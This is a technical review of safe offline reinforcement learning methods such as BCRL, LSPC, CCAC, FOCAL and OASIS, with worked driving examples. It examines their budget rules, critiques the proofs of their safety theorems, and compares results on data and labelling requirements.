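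C2IQL trains with discounted costs, then converts its estimates to undiscounted costs. Zifan Liu, Xinran Li and Jun Zhang first extend IQL to constrained tasks, estimating cost under the same implicit policy as the reward critic. LSPC's cost critic instead estimates cost under a cautious policy, so it can underestimate the cost of a policy that takes more risk for reward.

A second model then reconstructs the undiscounted cost from the discounted values, and the policy takes the cost limit as an input. A single discounted value doesn't determine the undiscounted cost. A value of 1 could come from one violation at the next step or from ten units of cost spread over the next 1,000 steps, so the model has to learn from the data which is more likely. On DSRL, C2IQL earned more reward than the methods it was compared with while meeting several different limits.

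### Budget-conditioned reachability

Even with an undiscounted and perfectly accurate cost estimate, a method still needs a rule for updating the budget when outcomes are random. Brahmanage and Kumar address this with BCRL, which extends the reachability idea behind FISOR from forbidding all violations to allowing a budget of them. BCRL permits an action if the lowest expected future cost after taking it, $Q_c^*(s,a)$, fits within the current budget.

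The lane change from the previous section shows why exact subtraction fails. The road has an 80% chance of being clear and a 20% chance of dense traffic that costs at least 10, so the lowest expected cost is 2, which fits a budget of 3. But if the car uses its remaining 3 units when the road is clear, the expected cost rises to 4.4, because the low cost of the clear road was already needed to offset the high cost of dense traffic.

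BCRL therefore tracks an allowance $\delta_t$ that can differ from the remaining budget:

$$m_t=\delta_t-Q_c^*(s_t,a_t),\qquad \delta_{t+1}=V_c^*(s_{t+1})+m_t/\gamma.$$

Here $m_t$ is the allowance the car had to spare when it acted, and $V_c^*(s_{t+1})$ is the lowest expected future cost from the new state. With $\gamma=1$, the car above had an allowance of 3 and chose an action that needed 2, so it had 1 to spare. Its new allowance is $0+1=1$ on the clear road and $10+1=11$ in dense traffic. The average is $0.8\times 1+0.2\times 11=3$, the allowance it started with.

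The same calculation works for any permitted action. Adding the immediate cost to the average discounted allowance gives

$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}]=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c^*(s_{t+1})]+\delta_t-Q_c^*(s_t,a_t)=\delta_t,$$

because the first two terms on the right add up to $Q_c^*(s_t,a_t)$. Brahmanage and Kumar use this step to prove that any policy restricted to permitted actions meets the limit on expected cost. The new allowance is also never lower than $V_c^*(s_{t+1})$, so at least one action is always permitted. In a deterministic environment, the rule reduces to exact subtraction.

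The proof bounds the average cost over trips. A car that started with an allowance of 3 may incur 11 in dense traffic, which would be unacceptable to a user who wanted every trip to stay within 3. The proof also assumes exact values for $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ and applies to discounted cost. If the critic overestimated the cost in dense traffic as 14 but still estimated the lane change at 2, the car would receive an allowance of 15 instead of 11.

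### Whether the objection applies to CCAC

CAPS uses exact subtraction together with the lowest achievable cost, so the objection applies to it directly. CCAC also subtracts exactly, but its cost critic is meant to estimate the cost of the policy's own later driving. An accurate critic would estimate the cost of the lane change at 4.4 for a budget of 3, which would discourage the actor from choosing it.

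CCAC's labels make that estimate hard to learn. A recorded trip is labeled 3 at the lane change only if its later cost was 3, so no trip with that label went on to dense traffic. The critic's Bellman target then comes only from trips that reached the clear road. The classifier doesn't help, because four out of five lane changes may have ended within the budget.

At deployment, the car can still reach dense traffic with 3 units of its cost budget left. No driver in the data could have had a label of 3 in dense traffic, since the lowest possible cost there was 10. The actor therefore has to extrapolate in the state where a mistake is most dangerous. CDT's cost target has the same problem.

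BCRL chooses allowances itself instead of using hindsight labels. It first trains cost critics with IQL, ignoring reward. It then pairs each recorded transition with an allowance drawn at random between $Q_c^*(s,a)$ and the largest possible cost, computes the next allowance, and trains a policy for reward on the resulting data by advantage-weighted regression. For example, the data for an allowance of 2 can include braking with a cost value of 1, but not overtaking with a cost value of 4. No separate check stops the policy from choosing a forbidden action.

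Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with exact solutions in a small grid world where noise randomly changed some moves. BCRL stayed within the cost limit at every noise level and earned slightly less reward than the optimum, and the gap closed as the noise fell. On all 38 DSRL tasks, its average cost was within the limit.

For the MetaDrive tasks, they reported results for the version with exact subtraction, which averaged a normalised reward of 0.69 and a cost of 0.81 times the limit. Subtraction alone therefore seems unlikely to explain CCAC's negative reward on the same tasks.

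They also trained policies on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait and tested them in a simulator with heavy traffic. Each close encounter with another vessel had a cost of 1. BCRL's ships reached their destination in 88% of episodes, compared with 73% for CAPS, 23% for LSPC and none for CCAC. CCAC had the lowest rate of close encounters, 11% compared with 30% for the human captains, but largely because its ships left the route. They also averaged 21 metres per second, compared with 4.4 for the captains.

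## What the theorems prove

The safety theorems for CAPS and BCRL require exact cost critics. The results for LSPC, CCAC, FOCAL and flow policies depend on other conditions, such as closeness to an unknown optimal policy. Most of these results address a narrower question than whether a policy stays within its cost limit.

### LSPC's bounds on lost reward and excess cost

Let $\pi$ be LSPC's final policy, $\pi_s$ the safe policy that its decoder represents, and $\pi^*$ the best policy that meets the cost limit. Koirala and colleagues assume two limits on the distances between them:

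$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s)\le\delta_1,\qquad D_{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)\le\delta_2.$$

Write $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ for the expected discounted reward and cost of an episode, and $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ for the largest reward and cost of a single step. Theorems 1 and 2 are then

$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi}\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\delta_1/2}+\sqrt{\delta_2/2}\Big),\qquad V_c^{\pi}-\kappa\le\frac{2C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\delta_1/2}+\sqrt{\delta_2/2}\Big).$$

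The proof uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Pinsker's inequality turns each KL limit $\delta$ into a total variation of at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and the triangle inequality bounds the combined distance by the sum of the two. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because two policies that differ slightly at each step drift into different states, and the other comes from adding up costs over the episode. Since $\pi^*$ meets the cost limit, a policy whose cost is close to that of $\pi^*$ can't exceed the limit by much.

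The argument is sound, but the numbers are too large to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, a maximum step cost of 1 and both divergences at 0.01, the bound on excess cost is

$$\frac{2}{0.01^2}\times 2\sqrt{0.005}\approx 2{,}800,$$

although, as with DRCORL's similar bound, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Because costs are never negative, a tighter version of the proof could drop the factor of 2, which still leaves about 1,400. To limit the excess to one unit, the theorem would need both divergences to be about a billionth.

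Better algebra would not remove the whole problem, because small divergences between policies can be dangerous over a long episode. Suppose a car leaves the road with probability 0.0001 at each step and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. Its expected discounted cost is about 1. A second policy that raises the probability to 0.0037 has an expected discounted cost of about 27, even though the KL divergence between the two policies is below 0.01 per step.

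The assumptions are also harder to satisfy than they look, because $D_{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is infinite if $\pi^*$ never takes an action that the decoder sometimes produces. LSPC's decoder brakes on 88% of visits behind the slow lorry, so no finite $\delta_2$ bounds the divergence if the best policy under a generous limit never brakes there.

Koirala and colleagues argue that $\pi_s$ should intuitively be closer to $\pi^*$ than the behaviour policy is, which would make their bounds tighter than earlier ones based on the behaviour policy. Whether $\pi_s$ is closer depends on the cost limit. Suppose the best policy overtakes on 60% of visits, brakes on 20% and follows on 20%. The drivers, who chose each action a third of the time, have a divergence of 0.14 from it. The decoder, which almost never overtakes, has a divergence of 1.2.

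Theorem 2 formally applies to a policy optimised under the constraint $V_c^\pi\le\kappa$. An exact solution has no excess cost, so the bound matters only for a policy that has not solved the problem, and nothing in LSPC's training measures how far such a policy is from $\pi^*$. The same proof technique gives a more natural result without $\pi^*$:

$$V_c^{\pi}\le V_c^{\pi_s}+\frac{C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta_1/2}.$$

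This version needs only the first assumption and compares the policy with the decoder, whose cost a simulator could measure. At $\delta_1=0.01$ the added term is still about 700.

Critic errors affect these bounds through the divergences, although no critic appears in the bounds themselves. If the cost critic underestimates the cost of overtaking, the decoder outputs overtaking actions more often than it should. That changes $\delta_2$ by an amount nobody can compute without knowing $\pi^*$.

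### Whether more data closes LSPC's gap

Theorems 3 and 4 are stronger claims, but three steps in the proof fail. For a dataset of $N$ samples, the theorems bound both the lost reward and the excess cost by a quantity of order $N^{-(0.25+v)}$ for any $v>0$. Koirala and colleagues conclude that the excess cost vanishes as $N$ grows, and that an error of $\chi$ needs roughly $1/\chi^4$ samples. Halving the error would then take 16 times as much data.

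The proof starts from the average distance between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ in the states that $\pi^*$ visits, but the dataset contains the states that the drivers visited. Let $X(s)$ be the distance between the two policies in state $s$, and let $w(s)$ be how much more often $\pi^*$ visits that state than the drivers did. The average over the optimal policy's states equals $\mathbb{E}[wX]$ over the drivers' states. Koirala and colleagues replace it with $\mathbb{E}[X]$ on the grounds that $\mathbb{E}[w]=1$:

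$$\mathbb{E}[wX]\le\mathbb{E}[X].$$

This doesn't follow. Suppose half the recorded states are behind a lorry and half are on an empty road, and $\pi^*$ spends all its time behind the lorry. Then $w$ is 2 behind the lorry and 0 on the empty road. If the policies disagree completely behind the lorry and agree on the empty road, $X$ is 1 and 0 respectively. The true average is $\mathbb{E}[wX]=1$, but $\mathbb{E}[X]=0.5$. A correct version would multiply the right-hand side by the largest value of $w$, which is infinite if $\pi^*$ visits states missing from the data.

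The next error concerns the central limit theorem. Let $g(s)=D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s))$, and let $\bar g_N$ be its average over the $N$ recorded states. Under the paper's assumptions,

$$\sqrt N\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g]-\bar g_N\big)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $g$. The proof then states that the left-hand side converges to zero. It converges to a normal distribution, which is zero only if $\sigma^2$ is. With $\sigma=0.2$, the average over 10,000 independent states has a typical error of 0.002, and multiplying by $\sqrt N=100$ gives 0.2. With a million states, the error is 0.0002 and the multiplier is 1,000, which again gives 0.2.

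Correcting this step alone would remove only the extra exponent $v$ and leave a rate of $N^{-0.25}$. The claim for any $v$ was implausible anyway, because with $v=10$ doubling the data would shrink the bound more than a thousandfold. Koirala and colleagues suggest a practical range of 0 to 0.25 for $v$.

The most serious error comes last. The expected divergence has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\bar g_N+\big(\mathbb{E}[g]-\bar g_N\big).$$

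More data shrinks the part in brackets. The proof keeps only that part, which amounts to assuming that $\bar g_N=0$, so that the trained policy already equals the optimal one in every recorded state. LSPC doesn't minimise $\bar g_N$ and couldn't, because $\pi^*$ is unknown. With all three corrections, and $w_{\max}$ for the largest value of $w$, the bound on excess cost becomes

$$\frac{2C_{\max}\,w_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\bar g_N+O(N^{-1/2})\big)},$$

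which stays above zero unless training itself brings $\bar g_N$ to zero.

This can't happen in general, because LSPC's training losses don't contain $\kappa$, while the best policy depends on $\kappa$. If the best policies for limits of 10 and 40 differ, LSPC can't converge to both. More data doesn't guarantee a cost within the limit either. Behind the lorry, braking has a cost of 1, and the decoder's mixture of actions has an average cost of 1.13. If that were the whole task and the limit were 1.05, always braking would meet the limit. A policy that chose actions in the decoder's proportions would exceed it by 0.08 however many records it was trained on, because the proportions depend on the critics and the weighting, not on $N$.

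Koirala and colleagues require only that the dataset contain some safe data, and argue that even a single safe sample should ideally be enough to reach $\pi^*$ with infinitely many training iterations. But further iterations don't change the relative weights of the samples, which LSPC caps at 200. One safe action among a million dangerous ones with weights near 1 would receive about 0.02% of the total weight, however long training continued. A persistent error in the cost critic would similarly keep $\bar g_N$ above zero, whatever the size of the dataset.

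### The fixed point of CCAC's cost critic

Theorem 4.1, from Guo and colleagues, concerns CCAC's cost critic, which has to give over-budget pairs an estimated cost of at least $q_{\min}$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $d$ be the distribution of recorded pairs at a given budget, $\nu$ the distribution of generated over-budget pairs, and $\hat Q$ the critic's current estimate. Each update minimises

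$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a)-\mathcal T^\pi\hat Q(s,a)\big)^2-\lambda_c\Big(\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,Q(s,a)-q_{\min}\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives the new estimate:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathcal T^\pi\hat Q(s,a)+\frac{\lambda_c}{2}\,\frac{\nu(s,a)}{d(s,a)}.$$

Every update therefore adds a surcharge to the Bellman target, and the surcharge is largest for pairs that are common in $\nu$ but rare in the data. When the updates settle, the old and new estimates are equal. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to the next. Since $\mathcal T^\pi\hat Q=c+\gamma P^\pi\hat Q$ and the true cost values satisfy $(I-\gamma P^\pi)Q_c^\pi=c$, the fixed point is

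$$\hat Q=Q_c^\pi+\frac{\lambda_c}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{d}.$$

The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots$, and none of its entries is negative. Each pair's estimate thus rises by at least its own surcharge, plus a discounted share of the surcharges on pairs that may follow it. To lift every over-budget pair to the floor, it is enough that

$$\lambda_c\ge 2\max_{\nu>0}\Big[\big(q_{\min}-Q_c^\pi\big)\,\frac{d}{\nu}\Big],$$

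or zero if this maximum is negative.

The paper's proof uses a different formula, which multiplies $I-\gamma P^\pi$ by $d/\nu$, as if inverting a matrix product were the same as inverting each entry separately. The result can be too small, as an example with $\gamma=0.5$ and two over-budget pairs shows, ignoring changes in the budget. Pair A has no immediate cost and leads to pair B, which has a cost of 1 and leads back to itself, so their true values are 1 and 2. If the floor is 2, only A needs lifting. A makes up a quarter of the data and B half, and each makes up half of $\nu$, so $d/\nu$ is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The proof's formula gives A a factor of $0.5-0.5\times1=0$, so it allows $\lambda_c=0$ and leaves A below the floor. The simpler condition gives $\lambda_c=1$, which raises the estimates to 2.5 and 3. The theorem's main conclusion therefore still holds with a corrected multiplier.

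Such a multiplier could be far too large in practice, because it must be large enough for the pair whose estimate is hardest to raise. Suppose the floor is 60 and two over-budget pairs each have a true value of 12 and each make up 1% of the data. The first makes up 4% of the generated pairs and needs a multiplier of 24 to reach the floor. The second makes up 0.01% and needs 9,600. At 9,600, the first pair's estimate rises by at least 19,200. The estimate for a harmless action with a 1% chance of leading to that pair would then rise by about 190, enough to fail any realistic budget. CCAC avoids this by raising $\lambda_c$ only until the average estimate reaches the floor, but the theorem's guarantee for every pair then no longer applies.

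The generated pairs must also lie within the support of the data. Where $d=0$ and $\nu>0$, no Bellman error constrains $Q$, so the objective improves without limit as $Q$ grows. Guo and colleagues value the generator partly because it produces pairs absent from the dataset. The theorem can cover those pairs only if the process that generated the data could have produced them. For pairs outside the support, the critic's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

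The fixed point implies that, with exact updates, $\hat Q$ is never below the true cost of the policy, though Guo and colleagues don't emphasise this. However, this holds only if the Bellman targets average over the environment's real transitions. CCAC's hindsight labels select transitions by their outcome, so in the earlier example the Bellman error pulled the estimate for close overtaking towards zero, although its true average cost was 2. The theorem doesn't rule out this underestimate, because it uses the same transition matrix for the data and the environment.

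The theorem describes only the critic for a fixed policy, so it also does not show that the trained policy stays within its budget. A dangerous action that the generator or the classifier misses receives no penalty of its own.

### Error variance in FOCAL

Keswani and colleagues analyse how critic errors disturb the policy update. For AWR, suppose that the estimated advantage of a recorded action is its true value plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error differs from one training run to the next. With temperature $\beta$, the variance of the update, divided by the squared length of the error-free update, is

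$$e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}\big(e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1\big).$$

The variance of FOCAL's critic term is at most $\lambda^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_Q^2]$, where $\lambda$ is the step size, $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance of the critic's error, and $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ measures how strongly the action distribution responds to changes in the network's parameters. The table uses $\beta=0.5$, as LSPC does.

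| Standard deviation of the error | AWR: variance relative to the squared correct update | FOCAL: bound relative to its value at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 1 | 2,900 | 16 |

When the error grows fourfold, AWR's variance increases by a factor of about 8,000 and FOCAL's bound by a factor of 16. AWR also becomes biased even when the advantage errors average zero, because overestimates raise the exponential weights more than underestimates lower them. At $\sigma=1$, the average weight is 7.4 times the correct one.

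The comparison is less one-sided than it appears in the table. The AWR formula does not cap the weights, whereas LSPC and FISOR both do, which limits the variance but adds further bias. For FOCAL, the theorem gives only an upper bound, and the paper's bound on $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ contains the term $d_aL^2/\sigma_{\text{dec}}^2$, where $d_a$ is the number of action components, $L$ limits the decoder's sensitivity to its parameters, and $\sigma_{\text{dec}}$ is the amount of random noise added to each decoded action. This term grows without limit as the noise shrinks, and FOCAL's training loss uses decoded actions without that noise.

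This term addresses a real difficulty, because FOCAL follows the slope of a critic, and a critic with accurate values can still have wrong slopes. An error of $0.1\sin(100a)$ never exceeds 0.1 but changes the slope by up to 10. In the earlier throttle example, where the reward critic rose by 4 per unit of throttle, such an error could reverse the direction of the update.

Low variance also does not guarantee safety. If the hazard critic underestimates every action in a state by 4, its slopes are correct and the theorem's bound on the bias of the update is zero. But an overtaking manoeuvre with a true hazard value of 3 gets an estimate of $-1$, so FOCAL trains on it for reward. The theorem applies to a single transition whose classification is already fixed, so it does not cover misclassification.

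Proposition 1 in the same paper comes closer to a safety result. If the reward and hazard critics change by at most $L_r$ and $L_h$ per unit of action, the training target for a feasible transition lies within $\lambda_rL_r/2$ of the recorded action, and its estimated hazard is at most

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)+\frac{\lambda_rL_rL_h}{2}.$$

In the throttle example, the second term is 1.2, which is the rise that made the target unsafe. The target is certain to pass the test only if the estimate for the recorded action is $-1.2$ or lower, but the exact hazard value never goes below $-1$.

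The bound covers training targets, not the actions FOCAL decodes while driving. For those actions, Keswani and colleagues show only that at least one candidate is almost certain to be feasible as the number of candidates grows, provided that the hazard critic is exact and the decoder can produce a feasible action. They state that FOCAL does not guarantee safety in every state.

### Distance bounds for flow policies

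*Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* bounds the total variation and the Wasserstein distance between GSCO's refined policy $\pi$ and the flow's original policy $\pi_0$. Since a limit of $\delta$ on the latent KL divergence also applies to the policies, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$D_{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)\le\sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

For $\delta=0.02$, no action or group of actions can become more than 10 percentage points more likely or less likely.

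Bounding the Wasserstein distance takes more information about the flow. If the prior is standard normal, Talagrand's inequality, a standard result, limits the distance between the latent distributions to $\sqrt{2\delta}$. If the flow stretches latent distances by a factor of at most $L$, then

$$W(\pi,\pi_0)\le L\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

In the earlier example of an object in the road, the flow stretched a narrow latent band by a factor of 6. With $\delta=0.02$, the bound is $6\times0.2=1.2$, twice the gap between steering left and steering right. If the flow is nearly flat outside the band, a shift of 0.2 in the latent centre moves the steering by only about 0.05 on average, because few cases switch between left and right. The bound is loose here because it uses the flow's steepest slope everywhere.

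An algorithm can compute $\delta$ and enforce it during training, unlike $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ in LSPC's theorems, and the bound holds regardless of the critics' errors. However, the long horizon makes the resulting limit on cost very loose. If the total variation is at most 0.1 in every state, the argument used for LSPC limits the increase in discounted cost over $\pi_0$ only to $0.1/0.01^2=1{,}000$, ten times the largest possible cost. The cost of $\pi_0$ also depends on the reachability estimates used to weight the flow's training data, and the distance bounds do not limit the errors in those estimates.

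## The labels, data and tuning the methods need

All the guarantees so far assume that the recorded costs are correct. The methods don't determine what is unsafe, so someone has to define a cost function and apply it to the data before training. In the tasks that Guo and colleagues used, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot crosses a boundary or, in some tasks, exceeds a speed limit. In MetaDrive, collisions, leaving the road and speeding all have a cost. In the motorway example, overtaking on the wrong side has a cost of 0 if the gap stays large enough, so a policy trained on those labels could learn to do it, however accurate its critics are. Someone also has to choose what distance counts as too close, and a 10-metre rule and a 20-metre rule could give the same trip different costs.

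Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, regard writing down the cost function as the real difficulty. Benchmarks avoid this difficulty by supplying the function. The methods differ in what they need besides a cost function. The simplest, BC-Safe, uses behaviour cloning to imitate only the trajectories whose total cost is within the limit.

| Method | Cost per step | Whole trajectories | Safe examples | Unsafe examples | Limit known before training |
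|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | Yes | No | Some | Useful for contrast | No, but ε has to suit it |
| CCAC | Yes | Yes, to compute budgets | Low-cost segments | Yes, as over-budget pairs | No |
| FISOR | Only whether a violation occurred | No | Actions that avoid all violations | Needed to recognise infeasible states | No, it always aims for zero |
| CPQ | Yes | No | Actions whose estimated cost fits the limit | Useful for contrast | Yes |
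| BC-Safe | No, one verdict per trajectory is enough | Yes | Many whole trajectories within the limit | No, it discards them | Yes |

BC-Safe needs the least labelling and ignores rewards. However, changing the limit means selecting the data again and retraining, and even a perfectly filtered dataset doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Haroon and Fleming tested BC-Safe on 20 tasks, and it exceeded the limit on three, by 32% to 84%. They attribute this partly to trajectories near the limit. If the limit is 25, BC-Safe imitates a trajectory with a cost of 24 as readily as one with a cost of 0, so small imitation errors can take the policy over the limit.

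### How few safe examples LSPC can use

Koirala and colleagues assume that the dataset contains some safe samples, which is a much weaker requirement than BC-Safe's. Their thought experiment with a single safe sample has a coverage problem, in addition to the problem of fixed weights discussed in the previous section. A sample is one action in one state, so if the only safe sample shows a car on an empty road, it doesn't show what to do behind a lorry. Even a completely safe MetaDrive trip lasts at most 1,000 steps, so it provides safe actions in at most 1,000 states.

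A more useful condition would be that the data contain a comparatively safe action for every kind of state the trained policy visits. LSPC can learn such actions even from unsafe trips. For example, a driver might brake sensibly behind the lorry, then hit a barrier several times ten minutes later. BC-Safe would discard the whole trip, but LSPC can still give the braking a high weight because its cost critic also learns from what other drivers did after similar situations.

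The experiments use far more safe trajectories than the single-sample case. Koirala and colleagues report that unsafe trajectories often outnumber safe ones in their datasets. Guo and colleagues report that between 4.9% and 28.6% of trajectories are safe across nine DSRL tasks with strict limits. DSRL has about 2,000 trajectories per task on average, so even 5% would be about 100 safe trajectories.

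On MetaDrive, LSPC also drops transitions with cost values above 0.02. This extra filter places a stricter requirement on the data, which must contain actions that are safe in absolute terms. It is also in tension with the paper's argument that unsafe data should not be discarded because an unsafe sample may lead to higher reward. The ablations vary $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and $\xi$ but not this filter, so its contribution to LSPC's driving results is unknown.

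### CCAC with less data

Guo and colleagues trained CCAC on 75%, 50% and 25% of the data for six running and circling tasks and tested it with a limit of 5. Each cell below shows average normalised reward, then average normalised cost, with standard deviations. A normalised reward of 1 matches the best recorded trajectory within the limit.

| Share of data | CCAC | FISOR | BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
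| 100% | 0.91 ± 0.14 / 0.30 ± 1.09 | 0.45 ± 0.28 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.33 / 1.70 ± 3.21 |
| 75% | 0.90 ± 0.17 / 0.32 ± 1.33 | 0.49 ± 0.31 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.63 ± 0.32 / 2.12 ± 3.46 |
| 50% | 0.89 ± 0.19 / 0.52 ± 1.72 | 0.47 ± 0.26 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.63 ± 0.38 / 2.36 ± 4.01 |
| 25% | 0.84 ± 0.21 / 0.66 ± 2.22 | 0.48 ± 0.26 / 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.57 ± 0.43 / 2.68 ± 4.97 |

With a quarter of the data, CCAC's average cost more than doubled but stayed within the limit, and it lost little reward. BC-Safe exceeded the limit even with all the data and got worse as the data shrank. FISOR's results hardly changed, and its reward was about half of CCAC's.

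With 25% of the data, CCAC exceeded the cost limit on CarCircle, where its normalised cost was 1.10. The averages don't show this, and Guo and colleagues write that CCAC stayed within the limit on every task. On DroneCircle, with the same amount of data, its normalised cost was 0.96, with a standard deviation of 4.33. Those are roughly the figures that would result if three of the 60 test episodes had a cost of about 20 times the limit and the rest had none. FISOR's results also need some caution, because its normalised cost on CarRun with all the data is 0.00 in this test but 2.37 in the same paper's main comparison.

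### CCAC without safe trajectories

A smaller dataset can still contain trajectories at every level of cost. In a harder test, Guo and colleagues removed every trajectory with a total cost below 10 and set the limit to 5. On the speed-limit tasks, they removed those below 20 and set the limit to 10. No remaining trajectory met the limit, so BC-Safe, which imitates only trajectories that do, would have had no training data.

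| Tasks | CCAC | FISOR | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (2) | 0.96 ± 0.03 / 0.23 ± 0.27 | 0.74 ± 0.08 / 0.54 ± 1.90 | 0.99 ± 0.02 / 1.34 ± 0.74 |
| Circling (4) | 0.79 ± 0.24 / 0.17 ± 0.79 | 0.27 ± 0.18 / 0.17 ± 0.76 | 0.91 ± 0.17 / 2.58 ± 2.49 |
| Speed limit (3) | 0.86 ± 0.20 / 0.38 ± 0.20 | 0.47 ± 0.26 / 0.08 ± 0.27 | 0.88 ± 0.24 / 2.91 ± 2.87 |
| All nine | 0.85 ± 0.21 / 0.25 ± 0.56 | 0.44 ± 0.27 / 0.22 ± 1.05 | 0.91 ± 0.19 / 2.41 ± 2.45 |

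CCAC and FISOR stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, while CDT exceeded it on all nine. FISOR's success makes sense because it never uses a trajectory's total cost, so removing unusually safe trajectories still leaves it many safe steps in the others.

CCAC uses totals, but its budget labels fall as a trip goes on, so the last part of an unsafe trip can still serve as an example of driving with a budget of 5 or less.

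Copying those steps would not be enough, because a full trip with the same violation rate could again exceed the limit. The policy has to find stretches with fewer violations and join them, which researchers call stitching. CCAC's critics can help because Bellman updates pass cost estimates between trips that go through similar states. CDT has similar labels but imitates recorded sequences, which may be why it did worse.

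The labels mainly help CCAC reuse the ends of trips. A careful start still counts as over budget if the driver commits many violations later, but CCAC can learn that this driving is safe if other trips reach similar states near their end. This is likely for a robot moving in circles, whose early and late states look alike. It is less likely for joining a motorway, which a car does only at the start of a trip. With the safe trips removed, every example of joining would have a label of at least 10. The test doesn't cover this case because all nine tasks consist of repeated movements.

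### Generating data to suit the limit

When safe behaviour is scarce, another option is to generate more of it, as *OASIS* does (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024). It studies "tempting" datasets, in which most trajectories earn high reward at high cost and few are safe. Methods that stay close to such data become unsafe. Reweighting the recorded data helped when the dataset covered a full range of behaviour, but not when it was tempting, because reweighting can't supply missing actions. LSPC's CVAE also relies on weights, which is further reason to doubt that a single safe sample could be enough.

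OASIS trains a diffusion model on short sequences of states, each labelled with its total reward and cost. To generate a sequence, it takes a recorded starting state, fills in the rest with noise and removes the noise in steps. The user's limit determines the target cost, and the range of rewards in the data guides the choice of target reward. At each step, the model predicts the noise both with the target pair $y$ and without it, and combines the two predictions:

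$$\hat z=z_\theta(x)+w\,\big(z_\theta(x,y)-z_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the noisy sequence, and a larger $w$ guides the result more strongly towards the target. A second network infers which action leads from each state to the next. Learned reward and cost models then label the steps, and BCQ-Lag trains on the generated data as it would on ordinary records.

On six tasks with tempting datasets and a cost limit of 20, BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on all six when trained on the original data, with an average normalised cost of 3.2. When trained on data from OASIS, it met the limit on all six, with an average of 0.53, but its average reward fell from 0.78 to 0.55, and its reward on DroneRun fell from 0.76 to 0.13. Data generated by a CVAE led to violations on five of the six tasks, apparently because the CVAE produced nearly the same data whatever the target. On BallCircle, Yao and colleagues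 obtained a good policy from generated data less than 2% the size of the original dataset.

OASIS still needs the cost of each step, and a new limit requires new data and another training run. It also depends on its cost model, because if the model wrongly labels a close pass as cost-free, BCQ-Lag trains on that error. CCAC's generated pairs only raise cost estimates, so a mistake in them is more likely to make the policy too cautious.

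### Learning from weaker safety labels

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do not need a cost label for every step, although a person or a rule must still determine what is unsafe. The simplest label is the moment when a safety monitor stops a trip. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) turns this single label into a cost for every step. It trains a network to predict, from the trip so far, whether the trip will end in a stop. Each step's cost is the rise in that prediction. If the predictions before a stop are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The last cost includes a correction that brings the total to 1.

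Using these costs with BCQ-Lag cut violation rates to roughly a fifth on a simulated highway and a robot arm, without a statistically significant loss of reward. On the highway, label errors also harmed this approach less than they harmed two simpler ways of using stop signals. The errors included moving the stop by up to 15 steps and reversing the labels of 20% of trips.

Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop signals contain enough information for safe offline learning. But they didn't compare their method with training on true costs per step, so the experiments can't show how much is lost by using the weaker labels. Because each recorded trip ends at its first violation, its total cost is 0 or 1, and a policy can't learn from the data how to drive differently under cost limits of 10 and 40. Their proof that the inferred costs leave the best policy unchanged relies on undiscounted totals,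 which don't depend on when a cost occurs. With $\gamma=0.99$, moving a cost of 1 from step 200 to step 100 raises its discounted value from 0.13 to 0.37.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses approvals and rejections of whole trips, without knowing the cost function or the limit. Its model gives each step a factor, and the product of the factors is the probability that the trip has not yet broken the rule. Factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.45, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. According to Gelo and colleagues, TraCeS needs new labels during training, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

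In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) train a policy directly from two kinds of judgement about short clips: which of two clips is better at the task, and whether each clip is safe. Their method, PreSa, makes the actions in safe clips more likely and those in unsafe clips less likely, relative to a reference policy. They report that it outperformed offline methods that used the true rewards and costs. PreSa has no separate reward and cost models whose errors could build up over a long task. However, it also has no cost estimate to compare with a numerical limit, so a stricter standard would require new clip labels.

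Another kind of label is a small set of trips known to be bad, which could come from accident records, alongside many unlabelled trips. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) draws groups of trips from both sets and trains a cost model to give the bad group a higher average cost. If 10% of the unlabelled trips are good, a group of 20 of them contains at least one good trip 88% of the time. The policy then imitates the unlabelled trips, with more weight on those the model assigns a low cost. SafeMIL's median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's.

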